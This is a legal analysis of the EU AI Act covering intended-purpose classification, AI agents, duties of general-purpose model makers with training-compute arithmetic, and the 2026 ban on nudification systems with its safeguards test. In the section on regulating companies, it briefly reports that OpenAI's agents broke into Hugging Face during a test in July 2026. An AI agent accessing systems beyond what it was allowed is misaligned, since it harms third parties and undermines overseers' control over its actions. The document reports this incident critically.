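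A more serious weakness, I think the supporters' hardest problem, would remain even if the Commission fixed the drafting.

A careful company will respond to the presumption by excluding every Annex III use in every document it publishes. The presumption therefore gives companies a reason to write the exclusion that frees them from cooperating under Article 25. A company that does this must also stop seeking recruiters, banks and schools as customers. Some companies may prefer to build a separate hiring product and have it assessed, which would be good for applicants.

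### Several systems counted as one

A provider could also try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a product into pieces. A hiring product, for example, might have four modules, which convert CVs to plain text, remove duplicates, score each applicant's experience and draft a shortlist. The first two might each qualify as narrow procedural tasks, which the Act exempts. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would treat all four as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The exemptions for the separate modules would then no longer apply.

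Adding a recruiter to approve the shortlist would not change the result. The Commission considers human involvement relevant only as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory. Functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not contribute to the examination of an individual case can stay exempt.

This works well when one firm builds all four modules. When several companies build them, BSA fears that the maker of a harmless component will take on high-risk duties because a customer added it to a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 gives little support for that fear, because it classifies the combination, and under the Act the provider of the combination is normally whoever supplies it under their own name. A text converter sold for all kinds of documents does not need an exemption, because converting documents is not a listed use.

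Paragraph 90 is more troubling. It says that a component that would otherwise be exempt "will still be classified as high-risk" if it belongs to such a combination, but it does not say who would then owe the duties. It also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons; the intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 75. The Commission could resolve most of BSA's complaint by stating that the company that assembles the combination is its provider.

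BSA and DIHK also consider "material influence" too vague. BSA warns that the term could extend to an entire business process. DIHK worries that if a combination of systems profiles people, every system in it might become high-risk. Both want leniency for companies that misclassify their systems in good faith. The draft partly provides this, since the penalties it mentions are for providers who misclassify a system to get around the rules.

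### Agents, whose purpose changes with each instruction

Paragraph 75 also covers AI agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". But the user often supplies an agent's purpose after the sale. A small business might tell its agent on Monday to book flights, and on Tuesday to read the job applications in the inbox and reject the weakest twenty. Annex III lists the kind of work the agent does on Tuesday. The draft requires the provider to classify the system before it goes on the market, which is before either instruction exists.

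Paragraph 12 settles this question in advance. If the provider advertised the agent for any office task, without limits, hiring was one of its purposes from the start. If the provider consistently excluded hiring, Tuesday's instruction falls outside the intended purpose. Responsibility then depends on whether an instruction can change a system's purpose under Article 25.

BSA says that any high-risk use by a downstream business changes the system's intended purpose, and Schnurr's 2026 paper on the value chain comes close to this view. It raises the same difficulty as the forty CVs in case 4, because typing an instruction does not change anything the provider has written. CDT Europe, a civil society group, has asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' duties, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission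 has promised more detail in its separate guidelines on Article 25.

Agents that choose their own tools are a harder case. Suppose an agent told to fill a vacancy finds a scoring service by itself and relies on the scores. The draft's test concerns components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, but nobody configured this combination before the sale. Teichmann's principle that responsibility should follow control and foresight points to both the agent's provider, which decides which tools the agent can reach, and the employer, which chose the task. The scoring service's provider may have known nothing about either.

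DIHK would leave out agents that only move documents or coordinate routine work while people make the final decisions. That is reasonable for an agent that files applications by date, but not for one that decides which twenty applications a manager sees first, even if the manager makes every hiring decision.

### The presumption in the four cases

The presumption makes the most difference in case 4, the general assistant offered by the company that built its model. The company's stated purpose covers nearly everything, so the assistant would count as high-risk once the Annex III duties apply, unless the company rewrites its materials. This would help job applicants, because the employer who pastes in forty CVs would be an ordinary deployer with instructions to follow, and the company would have to test how its assistant ranks applicants.

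If the company excludes hiring instead, the HR manager may, as in the previous section, be the provider of a high-risk system with no right to help. The draft contains no model wording for an exclusion. To make one concrete, the company would presumably tell users, in its help pages as well as its terms, not to rank, score or filter job applicants. It would also have to remove recruiters from its advertising and sample prompts.

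As a side effect, the presumption might also affect the sexual images that some users request from the assistant. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the dangers of foreseeable misuse, so an assistant classified as high-risk because it could be used for hiring would arguably need safeguards against such images too. But the company could end this protection by excluding the high-risk uses.

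Case 1 does not need the presumption, because the firm already says it sells a hiring tool. The presumption would matter only if the firm relabelled the tool as an all-purpose business assistant, and the rule on combined systems would matter if the firm split the tool into modules. The model company supplies a model rather than a finished product, so paragraph 12 does not classify what it sells.

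The presumption does very little about the nudification apps in cases 2 and 3. It adds only the uses on the high-risk list to a system's purpose, and these apps fall under a separate ban. A developer who describes the app as a photo editor has also claimed a fairly narrow purpose, so the presumption would probably not apply. If it did, the developer would have to meet requirements designed for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which would do little for the people in the photographs. Paragraph 12 also would not reach the makers of the underlying models, for the same reason as in case 1.

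## The case for regulating the general model itself

An image model can make pictures of people before anyone builds an editing app or a nudification app on it. Some scholars and campaigners therefore think intended purpose is the wrong basis for regulating a general model. They would place duties on whoever trains the model, based on what it can do.

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the problem to the kind of software the Act's drafters had in mind. A typical example was COMPAS, a statistical program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The maker of such a program chooses a purpose, collects suitable data and tests the result. The Act's high-risk requirements follow the same order, but with a general model the purpose comes last. When a firm decides to use a general model to rank job applicants, another company has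 already chosen the training data.

Boine and Rolnick thought this would leave organisations that use general models with three options. They could ignore the law, keep general models out of high-risk work, or get access to the training data and retrain the model until it met the requirements. Boine and Rolnick doubted that schools or local authorities could afford the third.

A model's maker may also not know everything the model can do. OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-4 chess, but the model could play it badly, and researchers got another language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions. Harm can occur outside sensitive settings such as courts and hiring offices. Boine and Rolnick's list of harms includes sexual deepfakes of real women, which someone can make at home with a general tool.

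Many apps can run on one image model, so an authority that shuts down a nudification app leaves the model available to the next developer. A duty on the model's maker could affect all those apps at once.

### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. Academics and interest groups soon pointed out the gap, and the Council revised the text twice. In November 2021, it stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so supplying one should not trigger any duties. In May 2022, under the French presidency, it applied most of the high-risk requirements to general systems that might serve high-risk uses, unless the provider explicitly excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to avoid the requirements by simply writing the exclusion. Paragraph 12 of the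 Commission's current draft guidelines has the same main weakness.

In November 2022 the Council settled on a compromise that accepted some duties in principle and left the details to a later act. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

The position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 went much further. It covered "foundation models", meaning models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with help from independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have had to design them so that their output did not break EU law. Boine and Rolnick considered this a significant improvement, but they objected that some of the requirements were vague or impossible. For example, the text required an appropriate level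 of "predictability", which they said nobody could achieve for a general model.

National governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's position that autumn (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final Act dropped the term "foundation model" and kept a general duty to assess and reduce risks only for the most advanced models.

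### What the model's maker owes

Makers of ordinary general-purpose models must mainly provide information and keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission treats later versions from the same maker as part of the same model's life, so the hiring firm in case 1 should receive new information when its supplier changes the model. If it doesn't, it can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that a dedicated channel for such complaints opened in August 2026.

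The chapter barely regulates misuse of models in the ordinary tier. The closest it comes is the acceptable use policy that developers receive, but the chapter does not list any uses the maker must forbid or require the maker to check that customers obey the policy.

The systemic-risk tier is more demanding. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training has not finished. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of meeting the tier's duties. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

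Enforcement of the model chapter has begun, unlike that of the high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026). Supporters can point out that one authority can follow a limited number of model makers more easily than national authorities can follow every wrapper. But the authority is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

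### How much retraining makes a developer a model provider?

The Commission's one-third rule matters only to wrapper developers who retrain a model, since writing instructions for it involves no training.

To see how much computation a third is, take an imaginary model with 70 billion parameters. Its maker trained it on 24 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. For many large language models the Commission estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

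6 × 70 billion × 24 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 989 trillion operations a second but runs at half that speed in practice. On those assumptions the developer would need about 1.9 million chip-hours, or a thousand H100s running for 11 weeks.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, needs far less. Suppose the hiring firm fine-tunes this model on 100,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them once:

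6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 could do this in about a day. The threshold is roughly 80,000 times higher, so the firm would need about eight billion applications to reach it, nearly one for every person alive. Going through its existing data ten times would still leave it short by a factor of about 8,000.

The rule therefore exempts practically every wrapper developer, as the Commission seems to intend. The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", and it would be unreasonable to make a two-person firm write a model provider's documents because it trained a model for a day. But the rule measures how much training went into a change, and even a little training can alter what a model does well. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so an authority could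 in principle disregard the threshold.

Developers whose changes to a model exceed the threshold have to document only those changes. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, they also take on that tier's duties for the modified model.

A developer can also become a model's provider without doing any training. This happens when the maker supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the developer builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. The developer could then take on all of the chapter's obligations.

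### Does a widely copied image model count?

Whether the chapter applies in case 3 depends on which image model the app's developer downloaded. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models first released in 2022, is a useful test because anyone can download it and its makers published the models' training hours.

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* reports 150,000 hours on A100 chips for version 1. For a similar image model, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed. The calculation for version 1 is then:

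150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion × 0.5 = 8.1 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fifth below the Commission's indicator of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours, although under a heading left over from version 1. The same calculation gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, 8% above the indicator. Version 2 appears to be the unnamed "Model B" in the Commission's guidelines, since the chips and hours match.

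Either result could change. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is enough to put either version above or below the threshold. If the chips had run at 45% of their peak speed instead of 50%, version 2 would also fall below it. An authority could also make an exception and classify version 1 as general-purpose.

The figures below put the two calculations on one scale.

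| Training run or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the imaginary model on 100,000 job applications | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion version 1 | 8.1 × 10²² |
| Indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion version 2 | 1.08 × 10²³ |
| A third of a 10²⁵ training run | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |

The Commission's consultation draft suggested a much lower indicator, 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. Both versions of Stable Diffusion would have been well above that.

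### What this means for the nudification apps

Which side of the line the model in case 3 falls on makes almost no difference to the people in the photographs. If the developer downloaded version 1, its maker probably has no duties under the chapter. If it was version 2, the maker would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, as well as the documentation if its licence does not count as open-source. None of these duties concerns sexual images, and they would start only on 2 August 2027 because both versions were on the market before August 2025.

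Both model cards already list impersonating people without their consent as misuse, but neither maker can see what a downloaded copy produces. The app's developer would also be unlikely to become a model provider, because that would take about 67,000 A100-hours of retraining on version 2.

In case 2 the rented image model probably counts as general-purpose, so the model company must give the developer its documentation, including the policy that forbids the app. A developer who lies about the app gets the same documents as an honest one. The company can close the account, but the ordinary tier does not require it to look for violations.

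The company would have more obligations if its model were in the systemic-risk tier, as the model behind the general assistant in case 4 may well be. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. Sexual images made on a large scale could plausibly qualify as such a threat. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models can make these images too, which would give the company a fairly good defence.

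The Parliament's 2023 text would have done more in all three cases. Boine and Rolnick count Stable Diffusion as a foundation model, so its makers would have had to examine foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, whatever the training had cost. A company renting out an image model would have had the same duty. Supporters can fairly say that lawmakers tried only a weak version of their idea in the final Act. But this doesn't establish how well a model-level safeguard would work, especially in a downloaded copy.

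### Is computation a sensible measure?

The most common criticism of the chapter is that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of its ability. This measure can give odd results. In the Commission's own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters is above it because its maker trained it on far more text.

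Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, creates a bigger gap. The developer does not have to count the computation used to train the large model, even though the small one gains some of its abilities from it. The developer must count the computation used to generate the training examples, unless they are publicly accessible, but that may be a small fraction of the total.

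The 10²⁵ figure also becomes less accurate over time. The Act aims the systemic-risk tier at models that match the most advanced ones, and that standard rises every year, but the figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

Supporters can reply that a company knows how much computation it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. The amount is also easy to check, and exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which companies can contest. The Commission can also designate smaller models and adjust the threshold without a new law. These are good reasons to use computation to decide which companies the AI Office should question first, but they do not apply to image abuse, where the size of the training run is a poor indicator of the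 danger.

### Small models can do serious harm

Boine and Rolnick give an example of harm that depends little on scale or generality. Researchers repurposed an open-source drug-discovery model, and it identified 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The model had a narrow and respectable purpose, so neither its stated purpose nor a test for generality would have revealed the danger.

A lower threshold of 10²² FLOP would have required the makers of both Stable Diffusion versions to provide the same documents about copyright and training data, so the content of the duties matters more than the threshold. Supporters would do better to tie a duty to a specific ability, so that anyone releasing a model that makes realistic pictures of people would have to assess how others might abuse it. The Commission's indicator already depends partly on what a model produces, since it covers text-to-image models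 but excludes models that only play chess or forecast the weather.

A rule like this would cover both versions of Stable Diffusion without any arithmetic. It would also cover many researchers and hobbyists, though the legislators who wrote the 2026 amendment deliberately left people free to develop image-generation technology. Requiring an assessment before release would be compatible with that freedom if developers did not need permission to publish.

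### Who pays when the model is free?

A company that rents out its model can recover the cost of compliance from its customers, but a university group or a few volunteers who give their model away cannot. The Commission gave a related reason for abandoning the 10²² FLOP threshold. It said that several of its examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

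The open-source exemption also reduces the burden, but its conditions are strict. A maker loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, limiting the model to research, or offering it only on the maker's own website with paid advertisements. A maker can keep the exemption while imposing proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on using an open image model for nudification.

A fair rule for open developers would cover only what they do before release. They choose the training data and can test the model before publishing it, which nobody further down the chain can do for them. After release they no longer control the copies, so a recall order from the Commission would achieve little. Even under such a rule, the independent experts required by the Parliament's text could cost more than a volunteer project has, so small developers would probably need a simpler assessment or public help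 with testing.

### Regulating the company instead

A variant of this position would regulate the company that develops AI, with duties that depend on its size or research spending rather than on any one model or use. This would avoid arguments about thresholds for each model and cover what happens inside a company before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a test. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU learned of this from "a corporate blog post". Company-level duties already exist in the code of practice that model makers can sign to show compliance. Under its eighth commitment, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks,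 and give those people enough money, staff and computing power. Such rules suit the large companies that might appear in cases 2 and 4, but they would do little in case 3, where the model may come from a university group and the app from one anonymous developer.

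## The case for judging systems by foreseeable results and safeguards

A test of intended purpose covers an app advertised for nudification but may not cover the same app if its developer calls it a photo editor. EU legislators therefore added a second test when they banned such systems in the 2026 amendment. Since 2 December 2026, a system can break the ban, whatever its provider intended, if it foreseeably produces abusive images and lacks reasonable safeguards against them.

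Supporters of this approach would still classify products built for abuse by their intended purpose. They would judge general products by their foreseeable results and the precautions their providers have taken.

### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act as two new points. Point (ba) prohibits anyone from supplying or using AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing an identifiable person in sexual activity, without that person's consent. Consent must be explicit and relate to the generated material itself, so a woman who agreed to a beach photograph, or even a nude one, has not agreed to an AI version of it.

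Point (bb) applies to child sexual abuse material, as an older EU directive defines it, and has no exception for consent. It allows defences in national law, which can protect police investigating crimes and people testing whether a system complies with the ban.

In depictions of adults, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so a believable nude of a real politician standing on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. The ban also does not cover nudes of people who do not exist or pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Article 5(1b) exempts edits, such as a new background or better contrast, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Someone who sharpens a stolen nude photograph with AI therefore doesn't breach this ban, although other laws may apply.

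### Two tests for providers

Article 5(1a) limits a provider's liability to two situations. Under the purpose test, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material, whatever safeguards it has. For example, a developer who sells an app for undressing people in photographs cannot defend it by adding a filter that blocks pictures of celebrities.

Whatever its purpose, a system fails the safeguards test if its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make abusive images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A general image editor that could make such images but reliably blocks them is therefore lawful, as is an editor that has no safeguards but can only adjust colours.

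Providers will seldom be able to deny that nudity was foreseeable if their product edits photographs of people and can produce it. Reproducibility is harder to establish, and requiring it protects a provider whose system once made a bad image that nobody can obtain again. The Act does not specify how often a result must recur, so it is unclear how authorities will treat a system that fails once in a thousand attempts.

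The result must also be possible without "significant technical modification". Rewording a request doesn't modify the system, so a provider has to prepare for users who try that. Extensive retraining almost certainly is a significant modification. Changes that are easy to make but alter the software are harder to classify, because "significant" could refer to the effort or the effect. Going by effort would protect victims better, because providers would then have to prepare for easy changes, which many people will make.

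On the natural reading, the safeguards must both reliably prevent the abuse and correct misuse that the provider observes or that somebody reports. Suppose users of a photo editor make 100,000 attempts a month to create such images, and its filters stop 99.5% of them. That leaves 500 images a month, and some of the victims will complain. A provider that ignored those complaints would probably be in breach, even if its filters were as good as anyone else's.

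### What counts as a safeguard

Article 5 lists no safeguards, but recital 12 of the amendment gives examples. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The table shows who in the chain can apply each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing harmful material before training | Whoever trains the model |
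| Refusal training | Training the model to turn down abusive requests | Whoever trains or retrains the model |
| Safe prompt design | Writing standing instructions that rule out abuse | The product's developer |
| Guardrails, output controls and content filters | Checking requests and results while the system runs | Whoever runs the model or the product |
| Usage restrictions | Forbidding abuse and limiting what users may do | The model company and the product's developer |
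| Abuse detection, notice and action | Looking for patterns of misuse and acting on reports | Whoever runs the model or the product |

A ban on abuse in the terms of service is only one item on this list. A written exclusion may keep a general assistant out of the high-risk tier, but it is very unlikely to satisfy the safeguards test by itself.

Under recital 12, preventive measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abusive output. Using the industry's standard filter is not enough if the product still makes abusive images. A provider would be wise to test its safeguards and keep the results, because it may have to show that they work.

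The recital makes some allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures only if they are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs a web app can close an abuser's account, but a volunteer who published a downloadable program can do little more than withdraw the download, fix the next version and warn people about the old one. The recital has no similar sentence about prevention, so the leniency mainly covers what happens after release, and an open developer should still build in reasonable protection beforehand.

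### Checking consent

The ban allows products that make intimate images of consenting adults, such as a tool that performers use to edit pictures of themselves. Recital 12 calls for reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent, in line with data-protection law. That sentence is badly drafted because it refers to systems intended to make material "falling under this prohibition", and the purpose test already bans those systems outright. Legislators presumably meant systems intended for intimate images of real people.

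A tick-box for uploaders to declare that everyone in the picture agrees is unlikely to count as reliable, because it would record only the uploader's word. Asking the person in the picture to confirm would provide better evidence, but it would also link people's identities to intimate images of them, and a leak of those records could do serious harm.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) went further and proposed that any app for editing images of real people should have to obtain those people's consent, except for art and satire. Under this rule, someone brightening a wedding photograph would have had to ask every guest in it. Legislators did not adopt the proposal.

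### When the user breaks the ban

Different conditions apply to deployers, such as businesses that use a system in their work. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material, regardless of how good the system's safeguards are.

A studio that makes sexual deepfakes to order breaks the ban even if it has to get around the safeguards of a well-protected general assistant to do so. The assistant's provider may have done nothing wrong. A wedding photographer who adjusts the lighting with a dangerously unprotected image editor does not break the ban, although the editor's provider may. Recital 12 also excludes accidents, so the photographer would not be liable if the editor unexpectedly produced a nude.

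Intention therefore still matters, but for deployers the user's own intention counts. It may be fairly easy to prove, because the request often shows what the user wanted. The bigger limitation is that private users are not deployers, so a man who makes such images of a neighbour at home falls outside the ban, although recital 15 confirms that the ban doesn't prevent criminal prosecution.

### How the test developed

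The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. By March 2026, both the Council and the Parliament wanted to add a ban on sexual deepfakes. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Parliament's lead negotiator, with spearheading the ban. *AI Omnibus Update*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the ban among the contentious issues in the Parliament's position.

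The Council agreed its position on 13 March, and the Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March. According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note dated 17 April, the negotiators had agreed that the bans should cover both sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and should be narrow enough to avoid catching harmless systems. The Council's presidency thought that the compromise "reflects well the original Council text" and made the scope clearer. This suggests that the compromise owed more to the Council than to the Parliament, although the presidency had a reason to stress continuity because it was asking governments to accept the compromise.

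Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann responded to the two March texts during the negotiations. They wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, and noted that the proposals already contained part of what they wanted. They would have decided which systems to cover by looking at functions, possible applications, objectives and training data. The final safeguards test also refers to functions and training, but leaves the provider's objectives to the purpose test. An authority can therefore apply the safeguards test without proving what the provider intended.

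The final text is also stricter in one respect than the proposal by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, which would have banned systems whose providers "neither implement adequate safeguards nor take corrective action". Read literally, that wording would have spared a provider that took no precautions but dealt with abuse after it happened. The final text requires both safeguards and corrective action.

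### Why supporters prefer this test

A large advantage of the safeguards test over tests based on purpose is that a provider cannot avoid it by choosing its words carefully. Even if the developer of a disguised nudification app calls it a photo editor in every document, an authority can examine what the app does and what safeguards it has, without needing a confession or an advertisement that reveals its purpose.

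The safeguards test also avoids the main weakness of a ban based on ability alone, which would remove lawful products along with abusive ones. If a product could be abused, the test depends on what the provider has done to prevent that, so a company that takes proper precautions can keep selling a very capable product.

The safeguards test bases responsibility on control, as supporters of purpose-based rules want. They judge control mainly by who chose the use, but under this test it also depends on who could have prevented the abuse. The provider of a general product may therefore be responsible for a use it never chose.

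Prevention matters especially for sexual deepfakes because removal comes too late. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material. Manipulated images of eight of the women were online at the time. The researchers criticise the existing EU rules for applying only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report the images.

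The approach has a disadvantage for lawful users. A provider that faces a large fine for letting abusive images through, but none for blocking too much, may block all nudity. Painters, medical illustrators and sex educators would then lose a useful tool, although the ban does not cover their work. The European Parliament and Council consider the ban proportionate partly because it requires only reasonable measures from providers of systems not intended for abuse, but a cautious company can still do more than the law requires. Supporters can accept this loss in general photo apps because people who need lawful nudes can use a specialist product with consent checks, though it would be harder to accept if no such products survived.

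### The rented model, the downloaded model and the general assistant

In case 2, the developer runs a nudification app on a rented image model. If the developer advertises the app as a nudification tool, the purpose test applies. If the app store listing describes it as an innocent photo editor, the safeguards test probably gives the same result. The images are foreseeable, users can obtain them repeatedly, and a developer who earns money from them is unlikely to have installed effective filters. The developer cannot rely on the model company's filters either, because those filters are not enough if the app regularly makes such images.

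Under the same test, an honest photo-editing firm can rent the same model and get a different outcome. Its product can stay on the market if the firm checks requests and results, tests those checks, and acts on complaints.

In case 3, the developer has downloaded the model and runs the app on rented machines. The developer's duties are the same as in case 2, even if removing the model's protection took heavy retraining. The only modifications that matter are those somebody would have to make to the finished app, and users of this app don't have to make any. Finding the developer may still be impossible, and a better definition of the offence cannot solve that.

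The safeguards test makes the most difference in Case 4, the general assistant from a company that trains its own model. Under a rule based only on purpose, nobody would be responsible under the Act for sexual images that people make at home. Now the company needs adequate safeguards, and it can use every kind listed in the table. It can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, and check requests and results. Authorities can reasonably expect more from this company than from a two-person firm that controls only the instructions and filters.

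The safeguards test does not make the company responsible for every image. If the company has strong, tested safeguards and somebody finds a new way around them, it may still be complying with the law. It would have to correct the problem once it noticed or received a report. A victim may find this unsatisfactory, but no provider can guarantee that its safeguards will stop everyone.

### Does a company that supplies only a model fall under the ban?

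In cases 2 and 3, the company that provides the model may be best able to add safeguards. But the ban in Article 5 covers AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from models, so it is unclear whether the ban applies to a company that supplies only downloadable weights or API access.

The wording favours the company. Legislators referred to models elsewhere in the same amendment, so leaving them out of the ban looks deliberate. They added "AI model" to the rule on written agreements with suppliers, and a new Article 4a lets providers of "other AI systems and models" process sensitive data to correct bias. Recital 97 of the original Act treats models as components of systems and lists APIs and direct downloads among the ways to place a *model* on the market. Breaches of the ban also carry the Act's highest fines, and courts tend to be cautious about interpreting provisions broadly when the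 penalties are heavy.

There are also reasonable arguments for the opposite view. The safeguards test refers to a system's training and architecture, and recital 12 mentions data cleaning and refusal training. In case 2, only the model company could have done these things before the developer rented the model. Recital 12 also refers to open-source releases, which often consist mainly of weights. A model running behind an API arguably meets the Act's definition of an AI system, since it infers from its input how to generate an output. Recital 97 gives a user interface only as an example of what can turn a model into a system, so a company that adds filters, account controls and abuse monitoring may have added enough to make its model a system.

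None of these arguments is decisive. The references to training make sense for a company that builds an assistant on its own model, as in case 4. Open-source releases can include complete programs, and the Act's open-source exemption refers to systems. If every model running behind an API were a system, companies could hardly use an API to supply a model alone, which recital 97 allows.

Bare weights are therefore very probably outside the ban. API access is probably outside it too, but this is less certain, especially if the company supplies many other components with the model. A company can become a system's provider by adding something small, such as a web page where anyone can try its image model. That page is a system and needs safeguards. The same is true of a release that combines the weights with a ready-to-use program.

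This result is hard to defend as policy. Suppose the company in case 4 also rents its image model to other developers. The company must have safeguards against abusive requests typed into its own assistant. But if the same request reaches the same model through another developer's nudification app, the ban probably requires nothing from the company, even though it could run the same filter on both requests.

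The ban puts some indirect pressure on model companies. An honest photo-editing firm needs safeguards for its own product and may prefer to rent a model that already refuses abusive requests, although a nudification developer would prefer a model with no safeguards. However, the photo-editing firm has little power to demand details of the model's safeguards, because Article 25(4) requires written agreements only for high-risk systems.

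In October 2026, Shultz and colleagues asked for the new rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they doubted whether the ban went far enough. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted safeguards both in the models and in the ways people give them instructions. If another developer removes a model's safeguards, they would hold that developer liable rather than the model's maker.

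The exemption assumes that the maker built in some protection. This suggests that a company should be responsible for releasing a model without reasonable protection, and a developer should be responsible for removing it. Legislators would have to name models in Article 5 to achieve this with certainty, because guidelines cannot extend a ban. They could begin with API access, where the company handles every request and can prevent and correct misuse. For downloadable weights, the duty should cover only what the company can do before release.

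### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

A developer can read Article 5 carefully and still not know whether its own filters are good enough. This is a serious objection to a rule with such high penalties. The European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a business, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

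Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine depends on the size of the business. For small and medium-sized firms, it is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a developer with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. For everyone else, it is whichever is higher. "Small mid-caps", businesses that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, don't get the lower cap for this ban, though they do for breaches of the duty to mark AI-generated output. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €35 million, even though 7% of its turnover is only €7 million.

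Recital 12 addresses part of the complaint. A developer can compare its safeguards with the state of the art and measure how often abusive images get through, but it cannot know how low that rate has to be. The acceptable rate also depends on the product. One failure in ten thousand attempts might be acceptable in a little-used design tool but would produce many victims in an app with millions of users.

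A fixed list of required filters would give developers more certainty, but it would soon be out of date. It would also protect a company that installed everything on the list and then ignored evidence that people were getting around the filters. Laws often use a standard such as "reasonable" when precautions depend on the product and improve over time. But such a standard becomes clear through decisions and guidance, and this one is only days old.

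The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day it took effect, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. They will complement the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices, which date from February 2025 and so do not cover the new bans. Neither set is binding, and the Commission acknowledges this about the existing one. Developers would benefit most from examples of protections that pass and fail, including for downloadable products. A clear position on model weights and API access would also help, even if a court later disagreed.

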